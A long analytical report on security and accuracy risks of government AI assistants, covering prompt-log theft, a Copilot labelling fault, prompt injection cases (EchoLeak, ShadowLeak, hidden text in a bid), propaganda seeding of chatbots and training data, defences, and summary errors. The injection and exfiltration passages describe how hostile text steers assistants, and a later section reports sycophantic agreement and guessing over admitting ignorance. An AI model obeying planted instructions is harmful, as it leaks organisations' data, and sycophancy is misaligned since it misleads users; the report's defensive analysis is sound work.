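Officials can use classification guides to warn staff about combinations they already know to be dangerous, such as a unit's name with a date of travel. A firmer control is to stop any one assistant from searching the catering, personnel and travel records together. This also removes much of the reason for having the assistant, since one that can search only one collection at a time is not much better than the collection's existing search tool.

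### Stored prompts as a target

A log of prompts is a kind of compilation. If forty people in one office ask about the same port over a fortnight, anyone who can read the log will learn that the office is interested in the port, even if each question was harmless on its own.

In November 2026 US intelligence agencies discovered that hackers had broken into a system that could reveal much the same thing. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, used the system to analyse open-source intelligence, which is information that is public or for sale, such as news, social media and commercial satellite images. Starks (2026) confirmed the breach on 24 November in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*. A source told him that the exposure was limited and involved no classified networks or information.

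The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026) reported that the breach affected at least three agencies. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) identified one as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images and maps.

Anyone can read or buy public articles and satellite pictures elsewhere, so there is little reason to steal them from the CIA. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an adversary would be more interested in what analysts were searching for and which topics they were tracking, since this would show American priorities and blind spots. He added that such systems are hard to secure because they have to stay connected to the public internet.

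The hackers are believed to have used Artex, a freely available program that uses a large language model to automate the stages of a break-in, according to a Nextgov report cited by IBTimes UK. The FBI had warned about Artex on 13 November. In some earlier attacks, intruders using it had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that by 4 December American officials were "quite confident" that the hackers were affiliated with China.

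It is still unclear whether the hackers obtained any searches. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*, officials had not disclosed what the hackers saw or whether they copied anything. No public account has established that the system stored conversations with an assistant. The CIA does have an assistant for this kind of work, the OSIRIS platform, which summarises open-source material with a large language model, answers questions through a chatbot, and has users across the intelligence agencies (Aspen Institute, 2024). But nothing public identifies OSIRIS as the system the hackers entered.

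A spy would probably learn more from prompts than from searches. An analyst who types a port's name and "crane capacity" into a search engine reveals an interest in the port. If she uses an assistant, she may write that she is preparing a note for the deputy commander on whether the port could unload two heavy transport ships in March, and that the last note was too vague about the cranes. Her prompt also reveals who wants to know, why, by when, and what the command does not yet understand.

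An organisation can encrypt its prompt logs, let only a few administrators read them, and delete them sooner. If it keeps prompts for 30 days instead of a year, a thief who copies the log once gets about a twelfth as much. But security staff who discover a spill after two months can't look up what happened, and the law may require officials to keep some conversations as public records. A reasonable compromise is to move older prompts to a store not connected to the assistant, so that someone who breaks into the assistant gets only the recent ones.

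### The Copilot fault of early 2026

Organisations that use Microsoft 365 can label an email "confidential" and set a rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with this label. For some weeks in early 2026, the rule did not work properly. Microsoft acknowledged that an error in its code let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. It began releasing a fix in February.

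Microsoft said that the fault had not given anyone access to information they were not already authorised to see. Copilot makes at least two separate checks on an email, one on whether the user may open it and another on whether Copilot may process it. Only the second failed, so a clerk could not use the fault to read a minister's drafts.

The second check matters because an organisation may want to keep a legal dispute or a disciplinary case out of an AI system even when the person asking wrote the email. A summary can also lose the label on its source. If a manager asks Copilot what she did last week, and the summary includes two sentences from a confidential draft about a dismissal, she may paste it into a team update without noticing them.

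Users could have done very little about this, since they had applied the right label and their administrators had set the right rule. Only Microsoft could correct the code, but customers can test whether a control is still working and find out sooner when it fails. An administrator could put an email labelled confidential in every folder of a test account, containing an invented fact such as a meeting with a Mr Pemberton-Okafor on 31 June, and ask Copilot about him each morning. If Copilot ever gives the date of the meeting, the control has failed. A test email in the inbox alone would not have revealed this fault.

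### What accreditation and no-training promises prevent

Accreditation and the supplier's promise not to train on government data are both valuable, but neither prevents most of these leaks. Officials usually mention these two protections when they defend an assistant's security.

Accreditation means that government assessors have examined a system and approved it for information up to a certain level. They check, for example, where the computers are, who can administer them, how the system encrypts data and how well it separates one customer from another. These checks make theft harder, but assessors cannot use them to predict what three million people will later type into the system.

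A supplier's promise not to train on prompts prevents only one kind of leak. During training, the supplier adjusts the numbers inside a model so that it predicts its training text better, and the model may memorize some passages almost word for word. If a supplier trained a public model on an officer's prompt, a stranger could in principle get part of the prompt back in an answer. But a supplier that keeps its promise can still store the prompt, let its staff read it when they investigate misuse, hand it over under a court order, or lose it to a thief.

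| Leak | What accreditation does | What a promise not to train does |
|---|---|---|
| Staff paste text into a public chatbot | Nothing, because the chatbot is outside the approved system | Nothing, unless it covers the public version too |
| Staff put Secret facts into a Level 5 system | Limits who can reach them, but does not keep them out | Keeps them out of later models, but not out of the logs |
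| The assistant finds a file with an old permission | Nothing, because the reader has permission | Nothing |
| An answer combines harmless facts | Nothing, because the system may hold each of them | Nothing |
| Hackers steal stored prompts | Makes the theft harder | Nothing |
| A fault disables a label | May find the fault, if assessors test for it after each update | Nothing |

An organisation can avoid relying on a supplier's cloud by running a model on its own computers. *Generative AI for FFRDCs* (Maiya, 2025) recommends this for sensitive material. Maiya works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that the US government funds for advice. His free software, OnPrem.LLM, lets analysts summarise documents and ask questions about them without sending them anywhere.

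Local models deal well with the risk from suppliers, but they don't fix old permissions or prevent compilation, and somebody still has to guard the logs. They also depend on users choosing the right setting. In Maiya's example code, changing a single line switches from a local model to Anthropic's cloud. This is convenient for a researcher with public data, but an analyst who copies the wrong line could cause a data spill without pasting anything into a chatbot.

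### Whether an approved tool keeps staff off public ones

The best argument for issuing an assistant despite these risks is that staff will use one anyway. If the government does not provide a chatbot, they will paste their memos into a public one, and the government will have no control over those memos.

A second calculation with invented figures shows how strong this argument could be. Suppose that before the launch, 100,000 staff each sent five prompts a week to public chatbots, and that one prompt in 1,000 contained CUI and one in 100,000 contained classified information. They would cause 500 CUI spills and five classified spills a week. The government then launches a Level 5 assistant for a million people, who also send five prompts a week each and enter classified information at the same rate. Entering CUI into the new system is not a spill, so the only spills are the 50 classified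 ones each week.

If everyone stops using public chatbots, the total falls from 505 spills a week to 50. If half of the public use continues, the total falls to about 300. The total falls as long as the approved tool replaces more than about a tenth of public use.

The result for classified information looks worse, because spills rise from five a week to 50 even if everyone switches. But those spills would be on a system where government security staff can search the logs and delete what they find. If a Secret fact on a public chatbot is more than ten times as harmful as one on GenAI.mil, the approved tool is better for classified information too, provided that everyone does switch.

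There is very little evidence on how many personnel have stopped using public AI models in favour of GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published any figures. DefenseScoop's examples are encouraging, but they don't show that anyone stopped using the public versions. Personnel who had used commercial models for routine work were trying GenAI.mil, and some pointed out that it accepted controlled unclassified information and that advertising had made it better known than the older military tools. An infantry corporal who had used only commercial models used it to write procedures for his whole company. Two months after the launch, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had said little about how it was resolving the concerns that users and experts had raised.

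The CISA case shows that staff may not switch to an approved chatbot just because they have one. Gottumukkala used the public ChatGPT when the Department of Homeland Security already had its own chatbot, DHSChat. He may have had a good reason, and Grassley asked him for it. Staff will be tempted to do the same whenever the public product is noticeably better than the approved one, so the Pentagon's rule that new models must reach users within 30 days may do more for security than the Pentagon intended.

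The department could measure the effect fairly easily by counting visits to public chatbots from its networks before and after the launch, and by comparing units trained early with units still waiting for training. The count would miss anyone who photographs the screen and asks ChatGPT on their own phone.

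## How hostile or false text gets into an assistant's answers

An assistant bases its answers on the text it is given, and people outside the organisation write much of that text. A stranger can email an office a document containing a hidden instruction to the assistant, an attack known as prompt injection. A propagandist can publish a false story where the assistant's web search is likely to find it. Both can succeed without a password, even if the user follows every rule.

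### Why a model can't tell reading matter from orders

Suppose a clerk in a procurement office asks her AI assistant to summarise a supplier's bid. The software combines the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the bid into one text, and the model uses all of it to predict each token of its answer. The supplier may have added an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI system to describe the bid as the best value. The clerk will not see it, but the software extracts text of any colour, and the model may follow the instruction.

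Websites once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into an online form and the database carried it out. Programmers learned to send the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database could never treat the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, explains why the same fix does not work for language models. A model has no separate place for commands, because everything it receives is text to continue. Developers can mark where an outside document begins and ends and train the model to ignore orders between the marks. This makes the model less likely to obey those orders, but nothing in the software prevents it from doing so. David C thinks there is a good chance that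 nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

He compares the model to a deputy who has keys and can be persuaded to open a door for someone who doesn't. The damage therefore depends on what the assistant can access and do. If it can see only the bid, the worst result is a misleading summary. If it can also search the office's files, it may bring other suppliers' prices into the conversation, and if it can send data outside the office, the bidder may receive those prices.

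Government offices are particularly exposed because much of their work is reading what strangers send. A ministry has to open tenders, complaints, job applications and letters from the public, and an intelligence agency collects documents that hostile people wrote.

### EchoLeak

In 2025 the company Aim Security showed that a single email from outside an organisation could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose the organisation's internal data. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, is known as EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes it as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to click on anything.

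*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the attack relied on several ordinary features of Copilot working together. An attacker outside the organisation emailed an employee. When the employee later used Copilot, its search retrieved the email as possibly relevant, and the model treated part of it as an instruction. Copilot then collected internal data from outside the email and included it in a web request to an address the attacker could monitor. Copilot could already open everything the employee could, so the attack did not have to bypass file permissions.

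Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both said an attacker could exploit it over the network without an account or any action by the victim. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that it knew of no attack on a customer. The company was in the best position to look for one, but outsiders cannot easily check. The fix closed this route out of Copilot, but the assistant can still treat text it reads as instructions.

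Researchers soon demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the tool to find sensitive information in the inbox, add it to a web address and visit that address. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so a security office that mainly watches traffic leaving its own network could miss the theft and would need the supplier's logs to find it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after the researchers reported it, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

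GenAI.mil was probably less exposed to this kind of email at first, because it had no access to inboxes. A stranger would have had to get an officer to upload a document containing the hostile text. But the site also searches the web, where anyone can publish such text.

### Stories planted for machines

The best-studied suspected attempt to feed false stories to assistants is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin figures. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network publishes roughly 3.6 million articles a year, but one of its English-language sites averages only 955 visitors a month. Its operators may be writing for search engines and AI systems, or a contractor may be producing large numbers of articles to impress whoever is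 funding it.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) made the network widely known. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. It asked each chatbot about each claim once neutrally, once as if the claim were true, and once with a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48%, and gave no real answer in the rest. Six of the ten repeated the false claim that President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app, which was never available in Ukraine.

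An ordinary user's chance of getting a false answer was probably well below 34%, because a third of the prompts were designed to elicit misinformation and NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim even if they urged caution. Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda story, so the chatbots may have found many of the claims elsewhere.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts, five of them from NewsGuard, to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They ran each prompt four times in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site, usually while calling its claim unverified or disputed. All 34 came from very specific prompts that closely matched Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories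 in Armenia. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than deliberate manipulation of the models.

With only 13 different prompts, this study can't establish a general rate either. Its explanation also doesn't rule out manipulation. Someone who wants to plant a claim would do well to choose a subject that nobody else has covered, and the researchers accept that people can create data voids on purpose. They add that users will rarely see such material under normal conditions, because it appears only in response to highly specific questions about poorly covered topics. That may reassure the public, but intelligence analysts routinely ask such questions. The Pravda network also has sites aimed at Burkina Faso and Niger, countries on which an analyst may have few other sources for comparison.

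### Later tests

Researchers have since tried other questions, models and definitions of failure. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, tested how often four chatbots cited Russian state media and sites with links to the Russian state. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, counted "state-aligned propaganda" in answers about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported on a study in which the British think tank Demos used claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation set up by the founder of the Wagner mercenary group. NewsGuard repeated its own audit in *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025).

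| Source | Date | Sample | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | March 2025 | 10 chatbots, 15 claims, 450 answers | Repeating a false claim | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 4 chatbots, 13 prompts, 416 answers | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard | May 2025 | 10 chatbots | Repeating a false claim or not answering | 24% |
| Maristany de las Casas | October 2025 | 4 chatbots, 5 languages, 300 answers | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
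| FDD | October–November 2025 | 3 chatbots, about 180 questions | Citing a state-aligned source | 57% |
| Nilsson-Julien, on Demos | July 2026 | 5 models, 50 claims, 3,000 answers | Repeating claims uncritically or endorsing them | 16.6% |

FDD's 57% is the least useful of these figures here, because FDD counted Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as state-aligned sources, and an answer can cite a state broadcaster accurately, for instance to report what a government said. The two NewsGuard results are easier to compare if non-answers also count as failures in March. That month's rate would then be 52%, so the fall to 24% was large, unless NewsGuard had switched to easier questions.

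Maristany de las Casas found only two links to the Pravda network in 300 answers, which supports the more sceptical view of that network but not of Russian state sources generally. Neutral questions led to a Russian state-attributed source 11% of the time, compared with 24% for requests for evidence to support a fixed pro-Russian view. An officer who asks an assistant to back up a conclusion she has already reached is therefore more likely to receive propaganda than one who asks an open question.

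Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, is generous in calling the models tested in the Demos study, which he led, "frontier" models. They included two small versions, GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, and OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had retired its model and had offered it only to developers. The study's audit of the websites is more convincing. Of the pages it examined, 98% let AI companies' crawlers copy all their text, and the models' answers cited the operation's material through 437 separate links across a group of connected sites. Because the sites are connected, an analyst who counts three links as three confirmations may have only one source.

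In the most recent comparison, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard found that chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false story or did not challenge a false premise. A search page failed only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information, which was arguably an easier test to pass. But the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them.

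### Planted text in training data

False stories can also reach a model through the text it is trained on. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It found 37 English-language Pravda articles there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive adds about two billion pages, so 40,000 articles are at most one page in 50,000, but the share is much higher on subjects that few other sites cover.

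To test whether a model had absorbed such material, DFRLab gave an older Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening sentence of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Evidently a model won't necessarily reproduce a page just because it is in the archive, and Meta filters the data it takes. DFRLab could not properly test the Pravda articles because most of them are newer than the model.

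DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a particular phrase. Changing what models write about a war is probably much harder. DFRLab is right that the damage would be hard to undo. An administrator can quickly block a website from an assistant's search, but removing what a model has already learned may require retraining it.

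### What Google Search adds to GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil launched with answers grounded in Google Search, which can both correct errors and introduce them. Suppose a model's training text ends in January and a brigade gets a new commander in March. If someone asks in June who commands the brigade, the model will probably name the old commander unless it searches and finds the announcement. But if an officer asks who leads a small militia in the Sahel, the search may return only two pages, both from a propaganda network, and the model may repeat a false name from them. A security test of grounding therefore has to count a false answer as an error even when a web page supports it.

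The evidence on Gemini, the site's first model, is mixed. Alyukov and colleagues' percentages imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, yet nearly all the references to Pravda sites came from Copilot, so users can't rely on suspicious links to spot planted claims. Maristany de las Casas found that Gemini cited the fewest state-attributed sources of the four chatbots and sometimes refused loaded questions. Both studies tested the public version of Gemini, and the government version may search and filter differently.

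Staff who don't use the assistant will often use a search engine instead, and NPR's results suggest that this is no safer. But a results page shows each site's name beside its headline, while an assistant may merge text from an army press release and a propaganda site into one paragraph.

Stored copies of web pages, which one official called "catastrophic for accuracy", may have a security advantage. An assistant that reads a copy Google already holds does not have to contact the attacker's website, and both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak got data out through a request to an outside address. The copy can still contain false claims and hidden instructions.

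### Defences and how often they fail

The simplest defence against planted stories is an allow-list, which limits the assistant's search to approved sites. Blocking known bad sites is weaker because, as NewsGuard points out, the Pravda network keeps adding new addresses and its stories also appear on the sites it copies from. An allow-list works well for the officer with the travel memo, who needs little beyond official regulations, but badly for an analyst who needs local newspapers unknown to administrators. Approved sites can also carry planted text. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, and the public can edit Wikipedia.

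An allow-list of websites does not block hidden instructions that arrive by email. Developers try to help the assistant separate trusted from untrusted text by marking everything that came from outside. In experiments that Microsoft researchers published in 2024, this reduced the success rate of hidden instructions from more than 50% to less than 2%, but the attacks did not adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues let attackers adjust their text to each of 12 published defences, including Microsoft's. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The designers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

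Newer models resist better. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had reduced the success rate of its own adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, working in a web browser, to about 1%, and it still called this a meaningful risk. The company was testing its own product, and an attacker can send more than one email. If each has a chance q of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n emails works is:

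**1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

If each email has a 1% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If the chance per email is 0.1%, the figure is still almost 10%. Copies of one email would probably succeed or fail together, so the attacker would need to vary the text, but that takes little effort.

David C advises developers to rely mainly on ordinary software that limits what the assistant can do, since some hidden instructions will get through. He passes on a rule from an exchange between two developers, that an assistant reading a person's text should have no more power than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email couldn't search the ministry's files, because the stranger can't. This rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop a clerk from asking the assistant whether a complaint matches earlier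 ones on file, and that kind of check is a good reason to have an assistant.

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the university ETH Zurich, proposed a less drastic design in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and plans the steps, another reads the untrusted text but cannot change the plan, and conventional software checks where each piece of data may go. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for one without the defence, a much smaller loss of usefulness than cutting off the files altogether would cause. A sentence hidden in a bid could still make the summary misleading, because a model has to read the bid.

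Limiting what data can leave is easier. An administrator can stop the assistant from loading images or opening links at unapproved addresses, so that an attacker who has fooled the model still receives nothing. Asking the user to confirm before the assistant sends anything also helps, but only where the developer has recognised that an action sends data. In the EchoLeak attack, data left in a web request, which no employee would have thought of as sending a message. A person who approves forty harmless requests a day may also approve a harmful one without reading it.

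David C also recommends logging enough to spot an attack, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. Attackers usually need several tries to get their text right, so failed attempts to use a tool may reveal an attack early. However, a complete log is itself worth stealing.

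## What kinds of errors appear in drafts and summaries

An assistant also makes mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive it. It can invent information, but a summary can also mislead by leaving out an exception or reporting a guess as a fact. People often call all of these mistakes hallucinations, though each kind needs a different check.

Suppose the new regulation for the officer's travel memo says, "From 10/1/2026, staff on trips longer than 12 hours may claim up to $80 a day for meals, except at bases with a free canteen. The finance office will normally pay within 30 days." The old limit was $70. Her AI assistant could get the regulation wrong in at least six ways.

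| Error | What the memo says | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Staff must apply 14 days before the trip | Look for the deadline in the regulation |
| False citation | The right limit, with a reference to a paragraph on hotel bills | Open the paragraph |
| Wrong date or unit | The new limit applies from 10 January | Check which date format the source uses |
| Lost qualifier | The finance office will pay within 30 days | Search the source for words like "normally" and "may" |
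| Omission | Nothing about free canteens | List what the memo has to cover before reading it |
| Agreement with a leading question | Reasons why the limit "went down", because the officer asked why it had | Ask again neutrally in a new chat |

### Invented facts and false citations

The model invents the 14-day deadline because regulations often contain deadlines, so a deadline is a likely continuation of the text. The risk is greatest when neither the model's training data nor the retrieved passages contain the answer.

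Retrieval should make invented references rarer, but the model can still cite a real source for a claim the source doesn't support. This error is harder to notice because the link works.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reports on how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common, with significant problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

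The four assistants were about equally accurate, but Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15–24% for the others. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind would have been about 34% instead of 45%.

Quoting was a particular weakness. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article it cited, she had said they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The meaning is nearly the same, but a ministry that put Perplexity's version in a press release would misquote her.

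Searching the cited page for the exact words takes a few seconds, but few people regularly open it. In a Reuters Institute survey covered in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source. Officials may be more careful than people reading the news, but reviewers who do check can still miss errors.

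The 45% is not a general error rate. The journalists asked each assistant to use material from the broadcaster they worked for where possible, which probably caused some of the sourcing failures. They were also judging how AI companies' products treated their employers' work. By July 2026 the models were more than a year old, but the EBU was still citing the same results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

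### Old facts and wrong units

In late May 2025, more than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave a broadcaster an answer that named him as the current Pope. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. Such mistakes happen when the model's training text ends before an event, or when its search finds an old page. Copilot also described a bird flu vaccine trial as "underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. A reader checking the claim against the article would also have had to look at its date to catch the error.

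The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A question about how many of a brigade's vehicles are working is more like the earthquake question, because the answer keeps changing and old reports stay on file.

Someone who checks only that the numbers in a summary match the source will miss errors in units. For example, a summary that turns a radar's range of "100 nm" (nautical miles) into "100 miles" understates it by 13%, because 100 nautical miles is about 115 ordinary miles.

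### Lost qualifiers

Research papers are a good test of whether models keep qualifiers, because they contain many. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. The study counted a conclusion as broader than the original if the summary replaced a specific group with a general one, moved a result from the past to the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One paper found that the drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes over 26 weeks, at two particular doses. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group.

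When summarising, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 made conclusions broader than the originals in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models and experts who summarised medical articles for a professional newsletter stayed close to the originals. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of those articles as in the experts' summaries.

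This test is strict enough to count a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as an error. Many readers would not notice the difference, but it can matter a great deal in a military report, because a unit that was at a depot on Tuesday may not be there now.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models change how certain a text sounds when they reword it, which is closer to the problem an intelligence analyst faces. Five models paraphrased or rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. A separate model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. Depending on the model, the certainty changed in an average of 30–49% of sentences, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it.

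Using one model to judge others is risky, but the researchers compared its ratings with those of 129 people. The people often disagreed with one another, and the model's ratings were closer to the group's average than a typical person's were.

Repeated rewriting can make overstated certainty more common. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences once, 20% came out more certain than the original, and the share rose to 40% after it had paraphrased its own output five times. Text in a headquarters also often goes through several rewrites, from a report to a summary to a briefing slide.

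Asking the model to be careful helps only a little. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. The share of paraphrased scientific sentences with changed certainty fell from 51% to 40%, and the remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, an instruction to avoid inaccuracies led to more broad conclusions. The two studies also had different results for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At the lowest setting, Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty. Administrators can't rely on instructions or temperature to prevent these errors.

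### From "may be" to "is"

An assistant's summary can leave out the uncertainty in an intelligence report. For example, it could shorten "We assess with low confidence that a call-up of reservists may be under way" to "A call-up of reservists is under way".

The original contains two separate warnings. "May" describes how likely the call-up is, while "low confidence" means the evidence is thin, so one new report could change the assessment. Under US intelligence standards, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

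"May" has no agreed numerical value. Readers differ widely even on the similar word "possible", which some take to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026). Suppose that someone who reads the original puts the chance of a call-up at 30%, and that someone who reads only the summary puts it at 95%, allowing for the occasional mistake. As odds, the two beliefs are:

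**original: 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.43**

**summary: 95 ÷ 5 = 19**

The assistant multiplied the odds by 44 when it deleted six words and changed "may be" to "is". Under Bayes' rule, which gives the change in belief that new evidence justifies, an increase that large would normally require evidence 44 times as likely to appear if the call-up is real as if it is not.

Suppose a commander would cancel her battalion's leave if she thought a call-up was more likely than not. She would cancel it after reading the summary, but not after reading the original. The summary also makes her slower to correct the mistake. Suppose that the next day a traveller reports that the reservists' barracks is empty, which is four times as likely if there is no call-up. Someone who read the original would now put the chance of a call-up at about 10% and stop worrying, but the commander would still put it at 83%.

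If the summary had made a smaller change and said that a call-up was "likely" under way, many readers would still have put the chance at about 70%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites a study from 1967 in which people gave "likely" an average value of 72%.

Belem and colleagues' results give some idea of how often a qualifier would weaken or disappear. When a scientific sentence expressed low certainty, four of the five models made it more certain in 50–75% of cases. For radiology sentences, the figure was 25–30%. The lower figure is probably the better guide for intelligence reports, which, like radiology reports, describe a particular case and hedge a lot. Many of these changes would be smaller than the one from "may be" to "is".

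A reader who has the source can find lost qualifiers fairly easily by searching it for "may", "possibly", "according to" and "confidence" and checking whether the summary keeps each one. Software could do the first check. Maiya recommends automated checks of a model's output against its input, along with review by an expert.

### Omissions

Every summary leaves something out, and the model can't identify which detail would change the reader's decision unless the user explains what the summary is for. Nothing in the memo shows that the exception for free canteens is missing, so the officer won't discover the omission by reading more carefully. She could list in advance the points the memo has to cover, or ask the assistant separately for every exception in the regulation. The second method is quicker, but the model may miss the same exception again.

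Recent models still leave out more than good human writers do. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models against human ones, without telling them who wrote each summary. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and for faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the humans for coherence. The models' summaries were longer relative to the source, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

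A busy reader may well prefer the smoother summary, which is a problem if she also takes its smoothness as a sign that it is complete.

### Leading questions

If the officer asks why the meal allowance went down, the model has to continue a conversation that already assumes it did. Training may make the model more likely to accept that assumption, because developers adjust models partly according to which answers people like, and people tend to like agreement. Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable.

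Maristany de las Casas's comparison of loaded and neutral questions supports the same conclusion, but it counted sources rather than false answers, and the models it tested are now about a year old. It is unclear how often the current models on GenAI.mil accept a false premise in ordinary office work.

Models can also reject a true premise. Two NASA astronauts spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When a Finnish broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, it replied that they had not been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Training a model only to disagree more often would therefore cause new errors.

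The user can test for this by asking the question neutrally, or by asking it once in each direction. A neutral version of "Why did the contractor miss the deadline?" is "When was the deadline, and when did the contractor deliver?" Someone who receives the finished memo can't do this, because the memo doesn't show what the user asked. They can only check the premise or ask to see the prompt.

### Whether stated confidence means anything

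Errors would be less of a problem if an assistant indicated which of its claims were likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence should be true. If only 70% are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The EBU and BBC did not measure calibration in this way, but they found that the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier round. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation instead of replying "we don't know".

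OpenAI researchers, whose work the EBU and BBC cite, attribute such errors to the way developers train and test models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always gives a higher average score than "I don't know". If the test also took away a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. A wrong name in a memo usually does more harm than a blank, so the second test is closer to what staff need.

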